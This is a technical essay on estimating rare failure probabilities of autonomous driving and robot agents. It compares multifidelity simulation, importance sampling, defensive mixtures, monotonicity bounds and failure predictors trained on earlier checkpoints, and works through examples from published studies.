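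If the margins have a correlation of 0.99, the simulators share about 78% of their failures, and ρ² is 0.61 for failures, compared with 0.98 for the margins. Most failures are only just past the limit, so a small difference between the simulators turns many of them into passes.

The normal distribution is also a favourable assumption, because it implies that the simulators differ in the same way in dangerous scenarios as in ordinary ones. A cheap simulator with perfect perception may match the expensive one closely on clear days and still miss every failure in low sun. If low sun is rare, those scenarios hardly affect the correlation between margins. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that, in general, the models must correlate on the statistic the tester wants. For a failure probability, this means they must classify the same scenarios as safe or failed.

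### Too few failures to measure the correlation

A tester could estimate the correlation from a pilot sample of paired runs before deciding whether to use the cheap simulator, but the pilot is likely to be uninformative if the agent is reliable. In the running example, 10,000 pairs contain on average 0.8 failures that occur in both simulators, 0.2 that occur only in the expensive one and 0.8 false alarms. About 45% of such pilots contain no shared failure, so the estimated correlation is practically zero or can't be calculated. In another 20%, every failure is shared and the estimated correlation is exactly 1. The formula for the best split would then give an unlimited number of cheap runs per expensive run.

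With a pilot of 100,000 pairs, the tester can expect eight shared failures, and the estimate of ρ² is typically off by about a third. That is usually accurate enough to show that the cheap simulator helps, but not how much. The pilot also takes a tenth as many expensive runs as plain Monte Carlo would need for the whole estimate, although the tester can reuse the pilot runs in the final result.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check a sample of error-prone records. In simulations for *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021), a validation sample covered 400 of 10,000 subjects. When one outcome was much more common than the other, some sampling designs tended to leave categories empty.

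Precision is much easier to measure than recall. In the running example, 625,000 cheap runs produce about 100 cheap failures, and rerunning those in the expensive simulator gives the precision to within about five percentage points. Together, these runs take as much compute as 6,350 expensive runs. Since recall can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed the precision. A measured precision of 0.5 therefore means that a control variate can save at most about 40% of the compute, even if the cheap simulator misses no failures. Measuring recall requires a sample of expensive failures that the tester found without relying on the cheap simulator, and such failures are rare.

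Some estimators avoid reporting a failure rate of zero when the sample contains no failures. *Multifidelity Rare Event Simulation*, a project that tests control variates on simple formulas with a failure probability of 0.0003, adds Bayesian versions that always give a rate above zero. The ordinary control-variate estimator had a lower error than plain Monte Carlo at every budget tested. The Bayesian versions did not beat plain Monte Carlo at every budget, but they improved relative to it as the budget grew. When a sample contains no failures, a positive estimate depends heavily on what the tester assumed beforehand.

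### SimFusion

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of driving simulators agree and used the results to decide which simulator should run each scenario. It tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian in one test and respond to a car cutting in front of it in another. Its expensive simulator, CARLA, modelled laser-scanner perception and vehicle physics, while the cheap one supplied the exact positions of obstacles and moved the car by simple equations. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a busy highway, with BeamNG.tech as the expensive simulator and the two-dimensional CommonRoad as the cheap one. The cheap runs were only 1.8 times faster in the braking test and four times faster for FrenetiX.

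Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and report that the results agreed in 78.5% of them for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX. They say that only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators and that the cheap simulator missed real failures much more often than it gave false alarms.

A footnote gives the precision and recall for both failures and passes, which is enough to work out how often each combination of results occurred.

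| | Labelled "Autoware" in the footnote | Labelled "FrenetiX" in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for failures | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Recall for failures | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Fail in both simulators | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Fail only in the cheap one | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| Fail only in the expensive one | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Pass in both | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| Implied agreement | 62.2% | 78.5% |
| Implied correlation | −0.14 | 0.05 |

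The agreement rates implied by the footnote match those in the main text only if the names of the two systems are swapped in one of them. The footnote's figures also imply that false alarms outnumber missed failures by factors of 1.8 and 3.3, whereas missed failures are more common according to the text. Swapping precision and recall would remove this second contradiction. The correlations would stay the same, because they don't depend on which simulator produced which kind of disagreement.

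Both correlations are close to zero and far below the break-even values of 0.96 and 0.80 for these speeds, so a control variate would have wasted compute on these scenarios. The agreement rates look better than the correlations only because most scenarios pass. A fake simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the expensive one 85% and 93% of the time, according to the footnote's figures, which is more often than the real cheap simulators did. If the text is right about missed failures, the fake simulator would have agreed 74% and 82% of the time, still more often than the real ones.

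These failure rates and correlations illustrate the problem, but they do not measure how closely the simulators would agree in everyday driving. Sorokin and colleagues combined random scenarios with scenarios from a search for failures to get a balanced set of passing and failing scenarios for comparing the simulators. The combined set does not represent any stated distribution of traffic.

SimFusion used a classifier, trained on the paired runs, to predict from a scenario's settings whether the simulators would agree. During a search for new failures, it ran a scenario in the cheap simulator if the classifier's score for agreement was above 0.8, and in the expensive simulator otherwise. All the methods had the same time limit within each test, and only failures confirmed in the expensive simulator counted.

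| Average confirmed failures per search | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | With a surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware, cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the expensive simulator, with 31% fewer expensive runs during the search. The time limit did not include the later runs that confirmed failures from the cheap simulator. For Autoware, collecting the paired runs for training also took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, those hours raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate's 99 seconds.

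Sorokin and colleagues' comparison with a random choice of simulator only partly supports their claim that the gains come from the learned choice. The learned choice found 17% more failures than the random one for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, this implies that choosing at random would have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the expensive simulator alone. Most of the improvement for FrenetiX therefore seems to come simply from using both simulators.

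They also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator and ran them in the expensive one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The paper does not give the sample size. Such misses matter little in a search that finds plenty of other failures, but an estimated failure rate would be too low if it counted every scenario that passed in the cheap simulator as a pass.

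### Checking scenarios where the simulators are likely to disagree

A learned prediction of agreement can also help to estimate a failure rate, provided that every scenario has some chance of an expensive run. In the second rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive, the cheap rater grades every output, and the expensive rater grades each output with a probability proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, capped at 1. For pass-or-fail results, the expected squared error is the chance that the two raters disagree, so a scenario with a 4% chance of disagreement is twice as likely to get an expensive run as one with a 1% chance. To keep the estimate unbiased, the tester divides each correction to a cheap result by the probability that the scenario would get an expensive run.

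Using a classifier to choose which scenarios to check can save far more compute than choosing them at random. Suppose, in the running example, that a classifier selects 1% of scenarios and that these include every one on which the two simulators disagree. The tester runs a million scenarios in the cheap simulator, then repeats the selected 1% and one in a thousand of the rest in the expensive one. This takes as much compute as about 21,000 expensive runs and gives the same 10% error as a million expensive runs.

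But the result depends on the classifier. If it misses the type B failures, about 20 of them end up among the scenarios that the tester samples at a rate of one in a thousand. The tester then has a 98% chance of finding none of them and reporting a rate about 20% too low. In most of the remaining cases, the tester finds exactly one, which counts as 1,000 failures and makes the estimate more than ten times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates still average out to the true rate, but almost no single test comes close to it.

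Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge a related "cold-start" problem, in which the tester has to predict where the cheap source is wrong before having many expensive results. The problem is especially severe for rare failures, because a classifier needs to learn from examples of failures the cheap source missed. In the running example, a pilot of 10,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such examples.

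## What happens when the cheap simulator misses a kind of failure?

The cheap simulator in the running example never shows a type B failure, because it gives the agent the pedestrian's exact position even in low sun. The effect on the estimate depends on how the tester uses the simulator's results. The true failure rate in the table is 0.0001.

| Use of the cheap simulator | Chance of drawing a type B failure | Estimated failure rate |
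|---|---|---|
| Draw only scenarios that fail in it | None | Settles at 0.00008 |
| Draw 90% of scenarios that way and 10% from the stated distribution | One in 500,000 runs | 0.00008 in about 98% of tests with 10,000 runs, and at least 0.00108 in the rest |
| Count its failures instead of making expensive runs | None, and false alarms count as failures | Settles at 0.00016 |

The first use leaves the permanent bias already described. The other two go wrong in less obvious ways.

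### When false alarms hide missed failures

When the tester only counts failures in the cheap simulator, false alarms can cancel out missed failures, so a better simulator can give a worse estimate. Suppose the simulator misses 20% of real failures and raises an equal number of false alarms. Its failure rate is exactly right, but if a developer removes the false alarms, it will be 20% too low.

Comparing overall failure rates does not reveal whether a simulator misses a kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues propose a test that a simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a set tolerance of the rate in real driving, with a set confidence. In their example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss, and the simulator does not pass at a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence. An improved version with 58 near misses in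 2,000 scenarios passes. But they note that close estimates can come from very different failures, and the test does not check whether the 58 simulated near misses resemble the 17 real ones.

Such a test is nearly useless when failures are rare. With 500 expensive and 2,000 cheap runs in the running example, there is a 69% chance that neither set contains a failure, in which case both estimated rates are zero and agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate simulator can pass this way when the real sample is small. They also want future versions to treat false alarms, which may be tolerable, differently from missed hazards, which are catastrophic.

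### Rare draws with large weights

Suppose the tester makes 10,000 expensive runs, drawing 10% of the scenarios from the stated distribution π and 90% from the scenarios that fail in the cheap simulator. The proposal density is then 0.1 π(x) + 0.9 π(x)/0.00016 for a scenario that fails in the cheap simulator and 0.1 π(x) for any other. A type A failure therefore has an importance weight of about 0.000178, and a type B failure has a weight of 10.

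About 4,500 of the runs end in type A failures, which contribute 4,500 × 0.000178/10,000, or 0.00008, to the estimate. The 1,000 or so draws from the stated distribution contain 0.02 type B failures on average, so about 98% of tests contain none. In those tests, the tester reports a failure rate of 0.00008 with a relative error of 1.1% and a 95% confidence interval from 0.000078 to 0.000082. The true rate is more than 20 standard errors higher than this estimate.

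In the other 2% of tests, a type B failure turns up and adds 10/10,000, or 0.001, to the estimate. This addition alone is ten times the true rate. The estimate becomes 0.00108 and its standard error rises to about 0.001, so the interval includes zero. The tester has found a new kind of failure, but it looks like an outlier in the data.

The estimates still average 0.0001 over many repetitions, but their standard deviation is 141% of the true rate, compared with 100% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

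### Why the usual checks give no warning

The tester calculates the reported error from the scatter of the weighted results. Nearly all of the true variance comes from type B failures, so a test without any shows almost none of it. The sample variance is correct on average, like the estimate itself, but only because it is very large in the rare tests that include a type B failure. Repeating the whole test doesn't help much either, because there is an 82% chance that ten repetitions all miss the type B failures and agree to within a few per cent.

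Another common check is the effective sample size, which measures how unevenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. Owen (2018) gives an example in which this measure works well, in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling. He estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. His first proposal made every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size was only 4.9 out of 10,000 runs, and one run had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, and the effective sample size rose to 7,470 out of 200,000 runs.

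But this check uses only the scenarios the tester has drawn. In the running example, the effective sample size is about 1,000 for all runs, whether or not the agent has type B failures. For the failing runs alone, it equals the number of failures, the highest possible value, because all type A failures have the same weight. Owen also warns that the formula treats the weights as fixed, although in importance sampling they are linked to the results.

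A low average weight is not evidence that the proposal misses any failures. The average should be close to 1 if the proposal covers the whole stated distribution, and in the running example it is. It drops to 0.00016 if the tester draws only scenarios that fail in the cheap simulator, because that proposal leaves out most scenarios. But the ideal proposal also has a very low average weight, equal to p, because it leaves out every scenario the agent passes.

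Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that an estimate can be far too low while its reported error stays small. In their example, a standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ, and the tester centres the proposal, the distribution used for sampling, on γ. With limits of 4 and −3.6, the true failure probability is 0.00019, and five sixths of it comes from values below −3.6. Each draw from the proposal has about a one in 70 trillion chance of falling below −3.6, so the estimate is 0.00003, about a sixth of the true value. The reported relative error after 10,000 runs is only about 2%, by a formula in the longer version of the paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

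The same thing happens with proposals that an algorithm finds. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a problem with two separate failure regions, letting it fit only one bell-shaped density. It found one of the regions and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. A version with two such densities performed well. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages by copying and varying the worst runs, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Owen found a similar problem with two normal variables, where a failure meant that either exceeded 6. The single density moved towards one variable's failures, and the estimate was about half the true value.

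### Defensive mixtures

Adding a share of the stated distribution to a proposal is an established safeguard. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, writes the proposal as

q(x) = λ π(x) + (1 − λ) q₀(x)

where q₀ is the tester's best guess and λ is the defensive share. Since q(x) is at least λ π(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. This matters a great deal for a proposal with thin tails. In the example with limits of 4 and −3.6, a lucky hit at −3.6 has a weight of about five billion, and after 10,000 runs it would add more than 500,000 to an estimate that should be a probability. With a defensive share of 10%, it would add at most 0.001.

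The bound on the weights also limits the variance, which for rare failures is at most about 1/λ times that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and reports that the results are not very sensitive to the choice unless λ is close to zero.

A small defensive share adds little error when the proposal is good. Hesterberg estimated the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws from a normal distribution centred on that limit. A defensive share of 10% raised the mean squared error by about 10%, and a share of 50% nearly doubled it. Both errors were still far below plain Monte Carlo's. The same proposal was a terrible choice for estimating the chance that the variable stays below the limit, and there a 10% defensive share cut the mean squared error by a factor of almost 80.

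In the running example, the defensive share removes the permanent bias and caps the weights, but it does not make type B failures common enough to see. Raising the share to 50% increases the expected number of type B failures in 10,000 runs from 0.02 to 0.1, so 90% of tests that size would still contain none.

Some methods choose the share from data. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies proposals that a tester has learned from earlier samples, and *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) shows the trade-off in a bound of the form

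e/λ + λ/(1 − λ)

where e grows with the error of the learned density. If e is 0.01, the bound is lowest at a share of about 9%, and if e is 0.25, at a third. But the tester would have to know how wrong the proposal is. Hesterberg suggests picking the share with the lowest estimated variance in a trial study, and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, gives an algorithm that estimates the best mixture from the samples. If a trial contains no type B failures, draws from the stated distribution look like a waste of runs, and minimizing the estimated variance pushes their share towards zero.

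Owen and Zhou added control variates to the mixture in 2000. Every component density integrates to one, so the average of its ratio to the mixture density is known exactly, and the tester can use these ratios to correct the estimate. Owen explains that, with the best coefficients, the variance is no higher than if the tester had kept only the runs from the best component, and the tester doesn't need to know which component that is. In the running example, only the stated distribution reaches type B, so the method guarantees only that the relative error is no higher than the 316% from 1,000 runs of plain Monte Carlo.

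*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) takes the opposite approach and leaves out the region where the weights exceed a chosen threshold, assuming that this region contributes little to the result. It reports significantly better performance than defensive mixtures in numerical examples. The method would also have a lower mean squared error here, since a constant 20% error is smaller than a standard deviation of 141%. But any threshold below 10 permanently removes every type B failure from the estimate, so such a threshold is a poor choice if the tester wants to know whether the agent is safe.

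### Ordinary runs and audits

A tester can also look for failures that the cheap simulator misses by making a separate set of ordinary expensive runs, with scenarios from the stated distribution. Comparing the two estimated failure rates is an inefficient way to do this. If the cheap simulator led the tester to expect a rate of 0.00008 and the true rate were 0.0001, the tester would need about 800,000 ordinary runs before the expected number of failures, 80, was two standard deviations above the predicted 64.

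A much better check is to rerun each failure from the ordinary runs in the cheap simulator. A single failure that the simulator does not reproduce proves that it misses something. In the running example, 150,000 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure, and the reruns take almost no compute.

The same runs can supply the missing part of the estimate:

p = P(fails in both simulators) + P(fails only in the expensive simulator)

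The tester estimates the first probability by rerunning the cheap simulator's failures, and the second from the ordinary runs. With ten million runs of the cheap simulator, which take as much compute as 100,000 expensive runs, the error in the first estimate is about 3% of p. If the cheap simulator has recall R, the tester needs 100(1 − R)/p ordinary runs to keep the error in the second estimate to 10% of p.

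| Recall | Ordinary runs needed | Chance that they contain no missed failure | Estimate if they contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | practically zero | 50% too low |
| 0.8 | 200,000 | 2% | 20% too low |
| 0.95 | 50,000 | 78% | 5% too low |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 99% | 1% too low |

At a recall of 0.8, the whole test takes roughly as much compute as 300,000 expensive runs, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo. Rerunning only the cheap simulator's failures saves far more, a factor of nearly 80, but that estimate leaves out type B failures. However, the tester must choose the number of ordinary runs without knowing the recall.

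Weighting the importance sampling estimate and the plain one by their reported variances would nearly discard the plain one, as in the earlier example. Owen warns against such weights in general, because an estimate and its estimated variance are usually correlated, so low estimates get too much weight. For proposals that improve over several rounds, he recommends weighting each round by the square root of its number. If the variance falls no faster than one over the round number, the combined estimate's variance is at most 12.5% higher than with the best weights of this kind.

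Auditing scenarios that pass in the cheap simulator is nearly the same as making ordinary runs, because 99.984% of all scenarios do. A few dozen runs are enough to expose miss rates like the 16% and 20% in SimFusion's audit, but they would probably find no failures in the running example, where only one in 50,000 scenarios that pass in the cheap simulator fails in the expensive one.

An audit needs fewer runs if the tester can guess which situations lead to failures that the cheap simulator misses. Checking runs that almost fail in the cheap simulator finds the failures it narrowly missed. This does not find type B failures if the simulated car, which always knows where the pedestrian is, stops with plenty of room.

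### Several cheap simulators

A second cheap simulator helps if it misses different failures from the first. If each misses 20% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if they miss the same failures because both assume perfect perception, together they still miss 20%.

The overlap between the failures that two cheap simulators show gives a rough estimate of what both miss, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose that, after checking in the expensive simulator, the first cheap simulator accounts for a failure rate of 0.00008, the second for 0.00006, and 0.00005 is common to both. The second simulator then shows five eighths of the failures in the first. If it also shows five eighths of all failures, the total rate is 0.00006 × 8/5, or 0.000096. The two simulators together account for 0.00009, so they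 miss about 0.000006.

This calculation assumes that the simulators miss failures independently. Simulators usually leave out the same things because those things are hard to model, so the real number of missed failures is usually higher than the estimate. If two simulators both assume perfect perception, their overlap contains no information about type B.

In his lecture, Owen also recommends giving every known failure mechanism its own component in the proposal, and mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. He adds that this mixture covers the mechanisms "that we know of".

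### An upper bound from monotonicity

Arief and colleagues compute an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it. Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if the agent fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable. It follows that if the agent passes one scenario, it also passes all milder ones. For example, if a car avoids a collision when the car ahead brakes hard from 20 metres away, it will also avoid one when that car brakes more gently from further away.

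The method has five steps:

1. Run a first batch of scenarios, preferably with many failures and near misses.
2. Mark a scenario as safe if some passing run was at least as extreme in every variable, and treat all other scenarios as possible failures.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes, and shift its threshold until every scenario that it classifies as safe is also in the marked set.
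4. Find the most likely scenario in each part of the network's failure region and centre a bell of the proposal on it.
5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the network's failure region, without any further simulator runs.

The network's failure region contains every real failure, so its probability can't be lower than p. The final estimate can still fall below p through sampling error, but the method limits the chance of a large shortfall. A poor network makes the bound too high, but the bound is still valid. The tester could use the marked set directly, but its jagged edge has many corners, and each needs its own bell. In a driving test, the marked set needed 5,644 bells, compared with 42 for the network.

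In the problem with two failure regions, the Deep-PrAE bounds contained the true value at every setting, even though the first batch came from the proposal with a single bell curve, which had missed one region. The upper bound computed without the network was up to 100 times looser.

In the driving test, an automated car followed another car for 60 seconds. The lead car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, so each scenario had 15 variables. Plain Monte Carlo found no crash in 10,000 runs, so the true rate is unknown. Arief and colleagues conclude that the single-bell and splitting estimates were too low, because two other methods gave higher ones. They also describe this test as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The relative error they report, around 1% from 1,000 runs, measures the sampling error of the bound and not how far the bound lies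 above the true rate.

### Ruling out an unknown kind of failure

Suppose the tester has measured type A accurately and wants 95% confidence that the failures the cheap simulator misses have a total probability of at most 0.00002. By the rule of three, this takes 3/0.00002, or 150,000, ordinary expensive runs without any such failure. At the speed of the industrial simulator in the first section, doing these runs one after another would take about two years.

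Without further assumptions, choosing scenarios more cleverly cannot reduce this number. Suppose each scenario independently has a 0.00002 chance of being a hidden failure. A pass in one scenario then gives no information about any other, so every untested scenario is equally likely to be a hidden failure. The rule of three therefore applies to any choice of scenarios. A defensive mixture, an audit or a second simulator can save runs only if the tester knows something about where the hidden failures lie.

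If safety margins vary **smoothly**, so that similar scenarios have similar margins, a test passed by a wide margin shows that nearby scenarios are safe too. Suppose a car passes a test with six metres to spare, and each 1 km/h change in its speed changes the margin by at most half a metre. All speeds within 12 km/h are then safe if nothing else changes, so two such runs can cover a range of 48 km/h. With ten variables that each need two values, covering every combination takes at least 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, runs. In practice it takes many more, because small changes in several variables can together use up the margin.

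A tester can look for violations of smoothness by changing scenarios slightly and checking whether the margin jumps. These checks cannot rule out a jump elsewhere, for example where the agent switches from waiting to turning. Renganathan and Booth note that an earlier method based on Gaussian processes can miss isolated failure regions if its first runs are not diverse enough.

A proven limit on the cheap simulator's error would be stronger evidence. Peherstorfer and colleagues explain that such limits exist for some simplified models derived mathematically from a full model. Only scenarios close to the predicted boundary between success and failure then need to be run on the full model, as in Li and Xiu's hybrid method. A driving simulator that leaves out the camera has no such limit.

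**Monotonicity.** With a single variable, one passing run at a level that only one scenario in 50,000 exceeds would bound the failure rate at 0.00002. For the same bound from one run with 15 independent variables, the tester would have to set every variable to a level that it exceeds in only about one in 750,000 scenarios. The agent may well fail such an extreme run, and the tester would then need many passing runs at less extreme combinations.

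Physics can support the monotonicity assumption, as it does for a car that follows another in one lane. But the assumption fails for the height of the sun, because glare is worst when the sun is low and disappears when it sets. It also fails for the time at which a pedestrian steps out, because stepping out later leaves the car less time to brake, until the pedestrian is so late that the car has already passed. The tester can look for pairs of runs in which the milder scenario fails and the harsher one passes. One such pair disproves monotonicity, but finding none in a few hundred pairs does not show that it holds for failures as rare as one in 50,000.

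**Known causes of mismatch.** Listing what the cheap simulator leaves out can save the most runs. Suppose it can miss failures only in low sun, which occurs in 1% of scenarios. If the missed failures have a total probability of 0.00002, they occur at a rate of 0.002 within low-sun scenarios, and ruling out that rate takes 1,500 low-sun runs instead of 150,000 runs across all scenarios. If the tester makes 10,000 runs in low sun, about 20 end in type B failures. That gives their rate to within 22%, an error of less than 5% of the total failure rate. The earlier test, also with 10,000 runs, would produce only 0.02 type B failures on average.

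The tester can support the claim that perception is the only cause by giving the agent exact positions in the expensive simulator and checking that its results then match those from the cheap simulator. The comparison can use the car's whole path, so even runs without a failure are informative. The tester can also check that every disagreement in the existing paired runs occurred in low sun.

These checks do not rule out a failure from some other cause in the remaining 99% of scenarios, and ruling it out by testing alone would again take about 150,000 runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that confidence in a simulator must be based on test results together with evidence about its physical models and how well it was developed. They propose a Bayesian calculation to combine this evidence, but leave it to future work.

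## Can failures of earlier checkpoints guide tests of the current agent?

An agent's training log contains many failures of its earlier checkpoints. These failures can help testers choose which runs of the current agent to do, just as failures in a simulator can. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on such logs to predict where an agent would fail, and used its predictions to find failures and estimate their rate.

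The experiments tested two kinds of agent in simulation. One drove a car around a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. The other balanced a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester could choose only the track or the pose, and everything else that varied between runs was random.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

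Each humanoid agent trained for about 275,000 episodes. After training, the median agent tested fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 test episodes would produce around three falls, too few to train a model to recognize dangerous poses. The training log contained many more falls, from earlier checkpoints.

Each training record contains the scenario x, the outcome and a description θ of the agent at that moment. A neural network learns from these records to predict the failure probability f(x, θ), and the tester then sets θ to match the agent under test. For θ, Uesato and colleagues used the stage of training and the amount of random noise that the agent added to its actions to explore. They dropped the earliest records, from when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

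A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the true failure probability is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g depends only on the scenario and h only on the agent. If earlier checkpoints fail once in 1,000 runs and the current agent once in 100,000, the same number of runs with the earlier checkpoints gives 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The network can't learn h accurately for the current agent because that agent hardly ever fails. But an error in h multiplies all the predictions for that agent by the same factor, so it doesn't change which scenarios rank highest, and it cancels out of the estimated failure rate. The predictions are useful even with this error, provided that the ratios between scenarios are right.

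### Why the proposal uses a square root

The ideal proposal that Beck and Zuev describe draws only failures, which is possible only if the scenario fully determines the outcome. When chance also matters, scenario x has its own failure probability f\*(x). A run drawn from a proposal q contributes π(x)/q(x) to the estimate if it fails and zero otherwise, so its average squared contribution is

∫ π(x)² f\*(x) / q(x) dx

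The average contribution is p for every valid q, so the q that minimizes this integral also gives the lowest variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral can't be lower than ( ∫ π(x) √f\*(x) dx )². It equals this bound when q(x) is proportional to π(x) √f\*(x).

If two scenarios are equally common, one where the agent fails 90% of the time should therefore get three times as many runs as one where it fails 10% of the time. A proposal proportional to f\* itself would give it nine times as many. Failures in the less dangerous scenario would be scarcer and have larger weights, so the estimate would vary more. If f\* is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing and the proposal draws only scenarios where the agent fails.

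The tester doesn't know f\* and uses the predictor f in its place. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a scenario x from the stated distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the agent in the accepted scenario, and record 1/√f(x) if it fails or 0 if it passes.
4. After many runs, average the records and multiply by Z, the average of √f over a much larger set of scenarios from the stated distribution.

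A scenario with a predicted failure probability of 0.04 has a 20% chance of acceptance, and a failure in it is recorded as 5. If Z is 0.002, that failure has an importance weight of 0.01. The predictor may have to score hundreds of candidates for each run, but scoring takes very little compute.

If all the predictions were 100 times lower, the records would be ten times higher and Z ten times lower, so the estimate would stay the same. The estimate is unbiased for any f that stays above zero, as long as Z is accurate. Uesato and colleagues also let the tester replace the square root with another power. A smaller power brings the proposal closer to the stated distribution, which helps if the predictor underestimates some failures.

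### Large gains for search, smaller ones for estimation

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 driving scenarios or 10,000 humanoid ones, runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails. The table compares the number of episodes needed. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% probability.

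| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimated rate, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimated rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

Training the predictor took about 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time reduces the speedup in finding a first failure to 27 times for driving and 61 times for the humanoid. Choosing from ten times as many candidates cut the median number of episodes further, from 5 to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid.

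Estimation gains much less than search because it has to account for all failures, while a search can concentrate on the easiest one to cause. The difference is large even with a perfect predictor. Suppose an agent fails half the time in a few extreme scenarios with a total probability of 0.00004, and 0.8% of the time in another 1% of scenarios. Its overall failure rate is 0.0001. A search that runs only the extreme scenarios needs about two runs to find a failure, 5,000 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo. But the milder scenarios account for 80% of the failure rate, so the best proposal for estimation spends 97% of its runs on them, and the agent passes most of those runs. Estimation with this proposal needs about 120 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

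An imperfect predictor widens the gap. Suppose it correctly gives a failure probability of 1 to the one scenario in 10,000 that always fails, but gives 0.0001 to all the others, which never fail. The estimate samples scenarios in proportion to the square root of their predicted probability, so each safe scenario has a weight of 0.01, and together they take up about 99% of the runs. A search with enough candidates would still run a failing scenario almost every time, because it uses only the ranking of the predictions.

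To check the estimates, Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million plain humanoid episodes. They argue that the predictor must cover all kinds of failure because the estimates were accurate, and would have varied widely if it had badly underestimated one kind. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an estimate that missed half of all failures would still be within a factor of three of the true rate. They did, however, also find a clear advantage at tighter and looser tolerances.

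### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

A developer can also use the estimates to decide which checkpoint to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent, taken at even intervals after the early stages of training. Under plain Monte Carlo evaluation, 36 of them never failed, so the tester could only choose among those at random. With the predictor, the tester picked a checkpoint that failed less than a third as often.

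Measuring the true failure rates took 160,000 episodes per checkpoint, or eight million episodes and 231 days of processor time in total. Two checkpoints never failed. Uesato and colleagues gave them a failure rate of one in 160,000, which they call conservative, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such a checkpoint could be as high as one in 53,000.

The last checkpoint was not the most reliable. The failure rate rose and fell during training, although an agent's average reward usually improves fairly steadily. Uesato and colleagues suggest that failures were too rare for the agent to learn to avoid them.

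The choice of checkpoint affects how to read the humanoid search results. The checkpoint tested for each agent was the one the predictor had rated most reliable, not the last one, so some of the predictor's training data may come from later checkpoints. Selecting a checkpoint this way can also favour one whose failures the predictor underestimates.

### Do later versions fail where earlier ones did?

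The product formula implies that training reduces the failure probability of every scenario by the same factor. This is stricter than assuming only that earlier and later versions fail in related ways. In practice, training may affect some kinds of failure much more than others.

The simplest test of the assumption is to replay old failures. Uesato and colleagues reran each scenario in which an agent had failed during training, starting with failures under the least exploration noise and, among those, the most recent. For the humanoid, replaying failures took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a new one, 11 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo but 300 times as many as the predictor. One of the five humanoid agents passed every replayed scenario, although in random testing all five fell at least once per 180,000 episodes on average. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than those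 in the test, so fewer than 20 of their recorded failures were valid test scenarios, and none of these caused another failure.

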